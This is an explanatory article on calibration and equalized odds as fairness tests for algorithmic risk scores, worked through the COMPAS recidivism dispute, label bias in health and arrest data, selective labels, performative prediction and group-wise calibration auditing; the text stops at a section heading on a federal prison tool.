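# Calibration and equalized odds as tests of fairness in algorithmic decisions

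## Risk scores, two tests of fairness, and the dispute over COMPAS

Calibration and equalized odds are two statistical tests of whether an algorithm treats groups of people fairly. They apply to systems that estimate how likely a person is to have some outcome (to default on a loan, to fall ill, to commit another crime) to help someone decide what to do about that person. Calibration requires that a score mean the same thing for each group. If the software puts defendants' risk at 60%, about 60% of them should go on to offend, whether they are black or white. Equalized odds requires that the software make the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates in each group. Of the defendants who never offend again, the same share in each group should be labeled high-risk, and likewise for the defendants who do offend again.

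On first hearing of the two tests, most people would want a fair system to pass both. In 2016, a public dispute over software used in American courts showed that a system can nearly pass one test and fail the other by a wide margin. Much of the research on fairness in algorithms grew out of that dispute.

### From a score to a decision

A *risk score* is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability of an outcome for a person. Using scores to make decisions requires a rule. The simplest rule, which Baumann (2025) takes as the basic case in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, flags each person whose score is at or above a *threshold* that is the same for everyone. A flag is a "positive" decision in the same sense as a positive medical test, so it may be bad news for the person (jail before trial) or good news (a place on a treatment programme).

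Later, when it is clear who had the outcome, each person lands in one of four cells:

| | Has the outcome | Does not have the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | true positive | false positive |
| **Not flagged** | false negative | true negative |

Almost every figure in the debate is a fraction made from these cells.

- The *base rate* is the share of a whole group that has the outcome.
- The *true positive rate* is the share flagged among people who have the outcome. What remains up to 100% is the false negative rate.
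- The *false positive rate* is the share flagged among people who do not have the outcome.
- The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

The true positive rate is the share of people with the predicted outcome who were flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of people without it who were flagged. The positive predictive value instead uses everyone who was flagged as its denominator and measures the share who went on to have the outcome.

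Calibration is a forward-looking measure. *Calibration within groups* holds when, in every group and for every score s, a share s of the people with that score have the outcome: P(outcome | score = s, group) = s. A weaker condition is *sufficiency*, which holds when group membership gives no further information about the outcome once the score is known. *Predictive parity* is sufficiency for a yes/no decision, meaning that the outcome is equally common in each group among people who are flagged, and equally common in each group among those who are not. Many authors use the term for the first of these conditions only, which is equality of positive predictive values.

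The backward-looking condition is *separation*, which means that among people with the same outcome, scores or decisions have the same distribution in each group. *Equalized odds* is separation for a yes/no decision, so it requires the groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, point out that all these criteria are "oblivious". An auditor needs only each person's group, prediction and outcome, and never looks at how the software arrived at the prediction. This makes the tests easy to run on a secret formula but limits what they can detect.

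### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and every person has a risk score of either 0.2 or 0.6. In A, 500 people score 0.6; in B, 250 do. The scores are calibrated in both groups, so 60% of the people who score 0.6 have the outcome, as do 20% of those who score 0.2. A decision rule flags everyone who scores 0.6.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
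| Score 0.6 (flagged) | 500 people, 300 with the outcome | 250 people, 150 with the outcome |
| Score 0.2 (not flagged) | 500 people, 100 with the outcome | 750 people, 150 with the outcome |
| Base rate | 400 of 1,000 = 40% | 300 of 1,000 = 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 300 of 500 = 60% | 150 of 250 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 600 = 33.3% | 100 of 700 = 14.3% |
| True positive rate | 300 of 400 = 75% | 150 of 300 = 50% |

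In both groups, people who are flagged have a 60% chance of the outcome and people who are not flagged have a 20% chance, so the decisions satisfy predictive parity. But they fail equalized odds, because among people who will never have the outcome, those in A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in B.

The false positive rates differ even though the threshold is the same for everyone and the scores are accurate. A has twice as many people at 0.6 as B, and 40% of the people with that score in each group do not have the outcome. This produces 200 false positives in A and 100 in B. A also has fewer people without the outcome, which raises its false positive rate further.

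Which group has reason to complain depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. If they are jailed, it is the harmless people in A. If they are given treatment, it is group B, because the rule misses half of the people who need treatment in B but only a quarter in A.

### What ProPublica measured

The case that made these tests famous began with *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica. It reported that COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program used across the United States, was biased against black defendants. The company Northpointe, which now does business as equivant, developed COMPAS.

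COMPAS gives a defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial. Northpointe does not disclose the exact calculation, but race is not an input. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that the scores come from 137 questions, some answered by the defendant and others filled in by officials from criminal records. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* later objected that most of the 137 items record a defendant's needs and are not used to calculate the risk score.

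The article opened with two petty thefts. An 18-year-old black woman with juvenile misdemeanours on her record got a risk score of 8, and a 41-year-old white man with armed robbery convictions got a 3. Two years later, he was in prison for a new burglary and she had no new charges. Such a pair makes a compelling story but proves little, because any imperfect score will produce some pairs like it. The article's argument depends on the statistics, which ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* lays out in detail.

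The reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to court records running to April 2016. They defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, the same period Northpointe's guide gives for the score, and excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. For the error rates, they also dropped people with less than two years of follow-up, which left 7,214. They counted medium and high scores (5 and above) as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in these scores than in low ones.

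| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a higher-risk label. Among those who were arrested again, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low-risk label. These large gaps clearly violate equalized odds.

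ProPublica also ran a regression on a slightly smaller sample and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, even after controlling for age, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person was later rearrested.

### What Northpointe answered

Northpointe rejected the charge outright. According to its summary, equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the reporters had chosen statistics that ignored the different base rates of black and white defendants, and the evidence of bias disappeared when the correct statistics were used. The statistics it considered correct were "accuracy equity", meaning that the score ranks defendants about equally well within each race, and predictive parity.

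Northpointe could cite ProPublica's own table as evidence of predictive parity. Among defendants labeled higher risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants were rearrested. Northpointe wrote, in a passage that ProPublica quoted in its reply, that the difference in false positive rates was "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently. The worked example above supports the company on this point, since it shows that accurate scores and a common threshold are enough to produce such a gap.

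Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminal justice researchers who did not speak for the company, also concluded in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that a given score corresponds to roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for either race. They compared rearrest rates in each risk band for 5,278 black and white defendants from ProPublica's files. Police rearrested 29% of white and 35% of black defendants in the low band, 53% and 56% in the medium band, and 73% and 75% in the high band.

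Reoffending rates for black and white defendants match even more closely at single scores than within bands. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, found that among defendants with a score of 7, 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants reoffended. Part of the six-point gap in the low band may come from grouping scores together. White defendants are concentrated towards the bottom of the scale, so those in the low band probably have a lower average score than the black defendants in it.

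### Why both sets of figures were correct

ProPublica and Northpointe were describing the same people. Of the black defendants, 805 were flagged but not rearrested. ProPublica divided that number by the 1,795 black defendants who were not rearrested and got 45%. Northpointe's measure divides it by the 2,174 black defendants who were flagged, which gives 37%. The 349 white false positives are 23% of the white defendants who were not rearrested and 41% of those who were flagged. Black defendants therefore fare much worse on the first measure and slightly better on the second, and both calculations are correct. The standard verdict is now that both sides were right, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) repeats it ten years later. Better engineering could not have given each side what it wanted, because sufficiency and separation are incompatible except in trivial cases,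 as Benger and Ligett state in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*.

The denominators are easy to confuse. ProPublica did so in its reply to the company, writing that 45% of higher-risk black defendants were misclassified, compared with 23% of white defendants with comparable scores. The correct figures for higher-risk defendants are 37% for black defendants and 41% for white defendants.

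ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* contains a similar error. It divides the true positive rate by the false positive rate to get a "likelihood ratio" of 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and infers that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one. But a likelihood ratio measures only how much a flag changes the odds of reoffending, and the two groups started at different odds. Black defendants started at about 1.06 to 1, and multiplying by 1.61 gives 1.7 to 1, or 63%. White defendants started at 0.65 to 1, and multiplying by 2.23 gives 1.45 to 1, or 59%. These percentages match the original table. The errors don't affect ProPublica's main finding, but they show how easily a false positive rate can be misread as a claim about what a flag means.

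The critics' case also had weaknesses. Flores and colleagues complained that the reporters had forced a yes/no split on a tool that gives degrees of risk. The objection has some merit, because a score that stands for a 60% risk is not a prediction that the person will offend, so it is odd to call it mistaken in the 40% of cases where the person does not. Yet a court that detains or releases people does make a yes/no decision, and that decision can be wrong.

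They also objected that the reporters had lumped medium and high scores together. They wrote that recommended practice is to repeat the analysis with only high scores, 8 to 10, counted as high risk. When they did this, the false positive rate fell from 42% to 14% for black defendants and from 22% to 5% for white defendants. The absolute gap shrank, but the rate for black defendants went from about twice the rate for white defendants to nearly three times, as ProPublica had reported when it tried the same thing.

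Another complaint was that pretrial defendants were the wrong sample, because Northpointe had developed these scales for people already under supervision after a conviction. This is fair, but it counts against Broward County at least as much as against the reporters, since the county was using the scores on pretrial defendants.

The regression compared people who had the same later record, as separation requires. Flores and colleagues thought it backwards to explain a score by a later arrest, but for a test of separation this is less strange than they suggest. The regression could not settle the argument with Northpointe, because a score can have the same meaning in both groups and still differ between them among people with the same later record.

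Both sides missed an error in ProPublica's data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had correctly dropped people with less than two years of follow-up who had not been rearrested, but had kept those who had. The dataset therefore included 998 too many reoffenders. Removing them lowers the overall base rate of reoffending from 45% to 36%. It does not change the false positive rates, which are calculated only from people who were not rearrested. The false negative rates barely change, so the racial gap ProPublica reported remains.

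COMPAS came close to predictive parity but did not reach it, and the corrected data slightly weaken Northpointe's case. In those data, the positive predictive value is 55% for black defendants and 49% for white defendants, which widens the gap from four points to six. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) reports a statistically significant difference between the two groups even in the uncorrected data.

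### Equal meaning is not the same as a correct number

Northpointe's defenders showed that COMPAS approximately satisfied sufficiency, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate. People often call this calibration, but strictly the scores could not be calibrated, because they are ranks from 1 to 10 and Northpointe did not intend a 7, for example, to mean a 70% risk.

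Suppose someone relabels the scores in both groups of the worked example, writing 0.9 for every 0.6 and 0.3 for every 0.2. Sufficiency still holds, because 60% of the people scored 0.9 have the outcome in both A and B, but calibration fails, because 60% is not 90%. If the threshold moves up with the labels, the rule flags the same people as before and every rate in the table stays the same. The inflated scores do harm when a decision-maker takes them at face value. A judge who detains anyone with a risk of 70% or more would detain nobody under the accurate scores and 750 people under the inflated ones. Because the scores exaggerate risk in the same way for both groups, a test that only compares groups would not detect the error.

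If a share s of the people with score s has the outcome in each group, then that share is the same across groups. Calibration within groups therefore guarantees sufficiency, but the converse does not hold.

Much of the literature uses "calibration" for both calibration and sufficiency. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls a score well-calibrated if it reflects the same likelihood of reoffending in each group, which is sufficiency. The "calibration" test in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) also tests sufficiency, since it compares black and white outcome rates at the same score. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) lists calibration and sufficiency as separate criteria, but informally explains calibration as the score making group membership unnecessary for prediction,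 which sounds like sufficiency. A blog post, *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*, correctly describes calibration as the stronger condition in its main text but gets the implication backwards in its notes on further reading. When a score is described as "calibrated," readers should check whether anyone compared the score with actual outcome rates or only compared one group with another.

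*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) converts COMPAS scores into probabilities by replacing each score from 1 to 10 with the share of all defendants at that score, black and white together, who reoffended within two years. A score of 7, for example, becomes roughly 0.6. These probabilities are calibrated for the pooled population by construction, but they are calibrated within each race only to the extent that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate.

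## Check what the recorded outcome measures

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which statistics to use, but both counted a defendant as a reoffender if the police arrested them again. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, since many offenders are never caught and some people who are arrested did nothing. Calibration and equalized odds both compare scores with a recorded outcome, so faults in the record distort both. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) points out that a classifier can satisfy either definition and still preserve a bias that is already in the data.

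### Missing outcomes in the worked example

Suppose the records in the worked example miss a quarter of the true outcomes at each score in group B and none in group A. The 300 recorded outcomes in B then correspond to 400 true outcomes.

| | Group A | Group B, as recorded | Group B, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rate at score 0.6 | 60% | 60% | 200 of 250 = 80% |
| Outcome rate at score 0.2 | 20% | 20% | 200 of 750 = 26.7% |
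| Base rate | 40% | 30% | 400 of 1,000 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 33.3% | 14.3% | 50 of 600 = 8.3% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 50% | 200 of 400 = 50% |

An auditor who has only the records will find perfect calibration, but a score of 0.6 actually means a 60% risk in A and an 80% risk in B. The difference in measured base rates comes entirely from bad record-keeping. The measured false positive rate in B is too high because 50 of the 100 apparent false positives were correct flags. The measured true positive rate is correct, but only because the records miss the same share of outcomes among flagged and unflagged people.

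This fault is called *label bias*: a systematic gap between the recorded outcome and the outcome that matters, which differs between groups. ("Label" is the machine learning term for the outcome a model learns to predict.) An auditor who suspects it usually doesn't know which outcomes are missing, but can still work out how much damage a given number of them could do. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derived bounds for this purpose. The extremes occur when the hidden outcomes all belong to flagged people or all belong to unflagged people. With 100 hidden outcomes in group B, the bounds are:

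- false positive rate: from (100 − 100) / (700 − 100) = 0% to 100 / (700 − 100) = 16.7%
- true positive rate: from 150 / (300 + 100) = 37.5% to (150 + 100) / (300 + 100) = 62.5%
- positive predictive value: from 150 / 250 = 60% to (150 + 100) / 250 = 100%

However the hidden outcomes are divided between flagged and unflagged people, both error rates in B stay below those in A (33.3% and 75%), so the rule still violates equalized odds. But label bias does overturn the finding of predictive parity. Each hidden outcome raises the outcome rate among either the flagged or the unflagged people in B, so at least one of those rates must be higher than the corresponding rate in A.

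Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova examined COMPAS on the assumption that police catch every black reoffender but miss some white ones. COMPAS passes a standard statistical test of sufficiency on the recorded arrests, but 20 hidden white reoffenders, less than 1% of the white defendants, are enough to make it fail. This is the worst case, in which all 20 have a score of 8, where the races already differed most. If the hidden reoffenders at each score can number at most a tenth of the recorded ones, 30 are needed to make COMPAS fail. The error-rate gaps are much harder to remove. Even if enough white reoffenders went uncaught that the two races truly reoffended at the same rate, the gaps would be larger than the measured ones under most assumptions about who the hidden reoffenders were.

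Label bias can also make a good score look bad. The same researchers built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. If 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest, that could explain the whole discrepancy.

### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-documented case of label bias comes from medicine. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial program that American health systems use to pick patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. They obtained the program's inputs and scores, and later health records, for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk.

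The program's makers had trained it to predict what each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and it was well calibrated for cost. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But the program was not well calibrated for illness, since at the 97th percentile of scores, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Care for black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, so a program that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill black patients are. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers looked to other barriers to explain the lower cost, such as transport, time off work, distrust of doctors and how doctors treat black patients.

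The study's most quoted figure is that removing the bias would raise the black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation in which the researchers swapped healthier white patients above the cutoff for sicker black patients below it, until patients of both races at the cutoff were equally ill. The simulation used how ill patients turned out to be, information no model has in advance. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, black patients made up 14.1% of the top group under the model that predicted cost and 26.7% under the one that predicted chronic conditions. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute the 46.5% figure to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the retrained model that made this replacement produced a smaller gain.

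Changing the label modestly reduced the top group's share of all costs, from 16.5% to 12.1%, and raised its share of active chronic conditions from 10.5% to 14.8%. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which cut the excess illness among black patients at a given score by 84%.

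Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by running an ordinary test of sufficiency twice, once against cost and once against illness. Any auditor with a second outcome measure can do the same. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that an audit should name the proxies a system uses and explain why they represent the goal. This takes little effort, and here it would have required someone to defend the choice of cost.

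### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

Criminal justice rarely has a second measure as good as a medical record, and the direction of the bias depends on the offence. For minor offences, the evidence suggests that police enforce the law more heavily against minorities. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) used the phone locations of 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida to measure their actual speeds. Police were 24% to 33% more likely to cite minority drivers than white drivers travelling at the same speed. Surveys suggest that white Americans use and sell drugs at least as often as black Americans, but black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

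Because of this, some researchers validate risk scores only against arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, checked whether those arrests are a fairer record. They examined about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states, each with one victim and one offender. Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a black offender. The gap was wide for robbery (36% against 19%) and small for murder and rape.

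Much of the gap came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, where 89% of the offenders in simple assaults were black, police made an arrest in 26% of cases. In the Nashville area, where 57% were black, police made an arrest in 54% of cases. Within each area, arrest rates for the two races were similar.

Arrest records may miss more white offenders for drug crimes and more black offenders for assaults and robberies. When a score is tested against new arrests of nearly every kind, as ProPublica tested COMPAS, nobody can tell from the arrests alone which group's offenders are missed more overall. An auditor should compute the bounds twice, first assuming that the missed offenders are white and then that they are black.

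### When more information makes a score worse

Label bias can also make the score itself worse. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show that adding inputs can do harm when a model learns from a proxy. Developers usually give a model every input they have, on the assumption that useless ones are harmless.

Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. For the same reason, that person is more likely to be arrested again, so a model that predicts arrests will use the address to raise their score. If the score is meant to predict crime, the address should lower it.

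Adding an input changes the mean squared error on the true outcome by V − 2C. V, which is never negative, is how much the input reduces the mean squared error on the proxy. C is the average covariance between the fuller model's prediction and the true outcome among people who are alike on the other inputs. If C is zero or negative, an input that improves predictions of arrests (the proxy) makes predictions of crime (the true outcome) worse.

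C depends on the true outcome, which nobody has, so researchers using data on 25,918 felony arrests had to simulate true offending. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped if people in heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and arrest record, and hurt if they offended sufficiently more.

Researchers tested this on synthetic records that mimic the hospital data from the cost study and include measures of health as well as cost. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and the other with only the 128 that describe current health. The smaller model found more of the seriously ill patients, and enrolled more black patients, at every programme size they tried. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) applies similar reasoning to written applications. If past evaluators favoured men, a model trained on their ratings picks up more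 of that bias when it can more easily infer an applicant's sex from the text.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Sometimes an earlier decision prevents the outcome from being observed. A defendant held in jail cannot commit a crime in the community, and an applicant refused a loan cannot repay it. This is the problem of *selective labels*, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains with the example of bail. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further cases in medical testing, hiring and child welfare. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) defines the outcome in bail cases as what a defendant would do if released. That is the right outcome for a judge to consider, but it can be observed only for defendants who were released.

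Suppose judges in the worked example detain half of the people who score 0.6, chosen at random, and release everyone else. In group A, the auditor sees 250 people at 0.6, of whom 150 have the outcome, and 500 people at 0.2, of whom 100 do. The auditor still correctly finds the score calibrated, but measures a false positive rate of 20% instead of 33.3% and a true positive rate of 60% instead of 75%. In group B, the two rates drop from 14.3% to 7.7% and from 50% to 33.3%. Selective labels can therefore distort the test of equalized odds even when they don't affect the test of calibration, because the auditor needs counts from the whole group to calculate the error rates but checks calibration separately at each score.

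A calibration test on released people is reliable only if judges' choices among people with the same score are unrelated to risk. But judges see things the score leaves out. If they release the safer half of the people with a score of 0.6, fewer than 60% of those released will offend, and an accurate score will appear to overestimate risk. If judges are better at spotting the safer people in one group, the auditor will find a difference in calibration between the groups that doesn't exist.

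If the information in the case files accounts for who was released, an auditor can correct for the gap by weighting. In the example, counting each released person at 0.6 twice restores the original table exactly. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines such weights with a model that predicts the missing outcomes. This approach can tolerate an error in either the weights or the model, but not both. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also fills in the missing outcomes with predictions, because a disparity computed only among accepted people can be misleading.

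None of this helps if judges acted on information that was never recorded. The result should then be reported as a range. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) lets the unseen outcomes take any value and calculates how much measures such as false positive rates and predictive parity could change. Accuracy is uncertain for the same reason. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that observed outcomes may overstate accuracy where it matters most, for instance if the people who were denied bail would not have reoffended.

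### Predictions that make themselves come true

Acting on a score can also change the outcome, an effect called performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to treat fewer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

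Suppose an auditor has data on 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and the model flags those it predicts will survive. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survive, slow-growing | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
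| Survive, fast-growing | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| True positive rate | 60% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 33% |

Twenty more people die within six months, yet the AUROC and both error rates improve. Only calibration gets worse, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and the recorded rate is now 20%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple setting with one yes/no feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. In such a setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has changed nobody's chances, because either the treatment stayed the same or the change had no effect.

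The warning disappears as soon as the hospital refits the model to the new records. Predicted survival for patients with fast-growing tumours drops to 20%, and the harmful model is calibrated again. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how such an error could become permanent. If a model gives stem-cell transplant patients less than a 10% chance of surviving, and doctors therefore stop offering them a machine that oxygenates the blood, nobody will notice if better machines could later save them. The same thing can happen to a social group that used to get worse care. An accurate model predicts worse results for its members, so doctors who ration treatment by predicted benefit give them even less care.

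A model's figures can also worsen after deployment because people used its predictions to prevent the outcome. If doctors give preventive drugs to the patients with the highest predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, many of the predicted heart attacks never happen and the scores look too high. An auditor who relied on the figures alone might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

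The auditor's best protection is to keep the data from before deployment and compare how patients in each group fare before and after, in addition to checking how well the score predicts. Other changes at the hospital can distort that comparison, so van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to a randomly chosen subset of caregivers. When a trial is impossible, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast.

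## Check calibration in each group

Once an auditor is satisfied with the recorded outcome, they compare scores with outcomes separately in each group. A plot and a short regression are enough, but chance can distort both, especially in small groups.

### Plot first, then fit a regression

To check calibration, an analyst can sort the members of each group into bins by score, then plot each bin's average score on the horizontal axis and the share of people who had the outcome on the vertical axis, with one curve per group. If the scores are calibrated, both curves follow the diagonal. A curve below the diagonal means that group's scores are too high. If the curves differ, the same score corresponds to different risks in the two groups, so sufficiency fails. Wide bins can mislead because the groups may have different average scores within the same bin, as probably happened in the low band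 of COMPAS.

Two numbers summarise each curve. The auditor converts each score p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fits a logistic regression:

log odds of the outcome = intercept + slope × log odds of the score

Calibrated scores give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme (the high ones too high and the low ones too low), and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. The intercept is the error at a score of 0.5, where the log odds of the score are zero. A negative intercept means a score of 0.5 is too high.

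To compare groups A and B, the auditor pools their data and adds two terms, one for membership of group B and one for that membership multiplied by the score (the interaction). The group term is the gap between B and A at a score of 0.5. The interaction shows whether the gap grows or shrinks as scores rise. Here are the results for three versions of the worked example, ignoring chance:

| | Intercept and slope in A | Intercept and slope in B | Group term | Interaction |
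|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate scores | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores inflated to 0.9 and 0.3 | −0.89 and 0.59 | −0.89 and 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| Original scores, with B's missing outcomes restored | 0 and 1 | 0.84 and 1.34 | 0.84 | 0.34 |

In the second row, the group term and the interaction are both zero, so the inflated scores show up only in the intercept and slope. In the third row, the positive group term means people in B are at higher risk than people in A with the same score. The positive interaction means this gap widens as scores rise.

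### How much of a gap chance can produce

Group B has 250 people with a score of 0.6. Even if their true risk is exactly 60%, the observed share will vary from sample to sample with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 250), or 3.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about ±6 points. With 50 people, the range would be about ±14 points. Narrowing it to ±2 points would take about 2,300 people with that score.

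Comparing two groups is harder still, because both rates have sampling error. With 500 people in A and 250 in B, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points, and an auditor would miss a true gap of that size about half the time. A finding of "no significant difference" in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that a score is fair.

Many audits summarize calibration with a single number, the *expected calibration error*, which is the average distance between the score and the observed rate, weighted by the number of people in each bin. Distances are never negative, so chance errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated score puts 500 people from one group at 0.6 and 500 at 0.2, chance alone produces an expected error of about 1.6 percentage points. For a smaller group with 50 people at each score, it produces about 5 points. An auditor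 who compared the two numbers would wrongly conclude that the score was three times worse for the smaller group.

In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) recommend a measure that removes most of this bias. It takes the squared gap in each bin and subtracts the amount expected from chance, which is r(1 − r) / (n − 1) for an observed rate r among n people. It then averages the results over everyone in the group and takes the square root.

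Suppose 66% of the people who score 0.6 have the outcome. The squared gap is 0.06², or 0.0036. With 50 people in the bin, chance is expected to contribute 0.0046, so the gap is no evidence of miscalibration. With 500 people, chance is expected to contribute 0.0004. Subtracting this from the squared gap and taking the square root gives an estimated error of 5.6 points for that bin.

The subtraction comes from earlier work. Petersen and colleagues combined it with a search for the largest number of bins at which the observed rate still rises steadily with the score, keeping at least ten people in each bin. In simulations where they knew the true calibration error, this estimate was less biased and less variable than the other measures they tried.

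A better formula can't make up for too little data. The researchers trained a model on records of young offenders in Catalonia and tested it on about 930 of them, looking at 41 groups of at least 100 people. The uncertainty was so large that they could say almost nothing about whether the model was fair. With national health records and groups of at least 2,000 people, they could tell that a depression model was better calibrated for some groups than for others. They advise auditors to report each group's error with its own confidence interval, and to let someone who knows the field decide how large a gap matters.

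All of this assumes that the auditor knows which groups to check. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) presents a method for finding miscalibrated groups that nobody named in advance. For a characteristic such as age, the method orders people from youngest to oldest and compares the cumulative share of outcomes with the cumulative share of predicted risk. If the two shares differ by more than they do when the data are shuffled, the method splits people at the age where the gap is largest, then repeats the process within each part. In models of death after a heart attack, the splits most consistently involved age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure. Because the method compares shares of the total, it would miss a score that was double the true risk for everyone.

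A score can pass every check so far and still be nearly useless. If the base rates are 0.4 in A and 0.3 in B, giving everyone their group's base rate as a score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between members of the same group. Petersen and colleagues therefore also ask for similar discriminative ability in each group.

### COMPAS overestimates the risk of women

The argument over COMPAS was about race, where the program came close to sufficiency. It does much worse on sex. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Downey reran the analysis on ProPublica's 7,214 defendants, again counting scores of 5 and above as higher risk.

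| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 36% | 47% |
| False positive rate | 32% | 32% |
| True positive rate | 61% | 63% |
| Positive predictive value | 51% | 64% |
| Rearrested among those not flagged | 24% | 33% |

The error rates are nearly equal, so COMPAS comes close to equalized odds for women and men. But flagged women were rearrested less often than flagged men (about half, compared with almost two-thirds). Downey found that women were less likely than men to be rearrested at every score, and that they received scores one to two points higher than men with the same actual risk.

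The margin of error on this 12-point gap is about 4 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The surplus of reoffenders in ProPublica's data inflates the figures for both sexes, but it would have to be much larger for one sex than the other to create a gap this large.

ProPublica also warned in its methodology article that police and courts might overlook how much less often women rated high-risk reoffend than men with the same rating.

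Downey calculated that giving both sexes the same predictive values as defendants overall would require a threshold of about 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women. The false positive rate would then be 39% for men and 9% for women, so error rates would no longer be nearly equal. Courts would also have to treat a man and a woman with the same score differently.

### The federal prison tool misjudges several races

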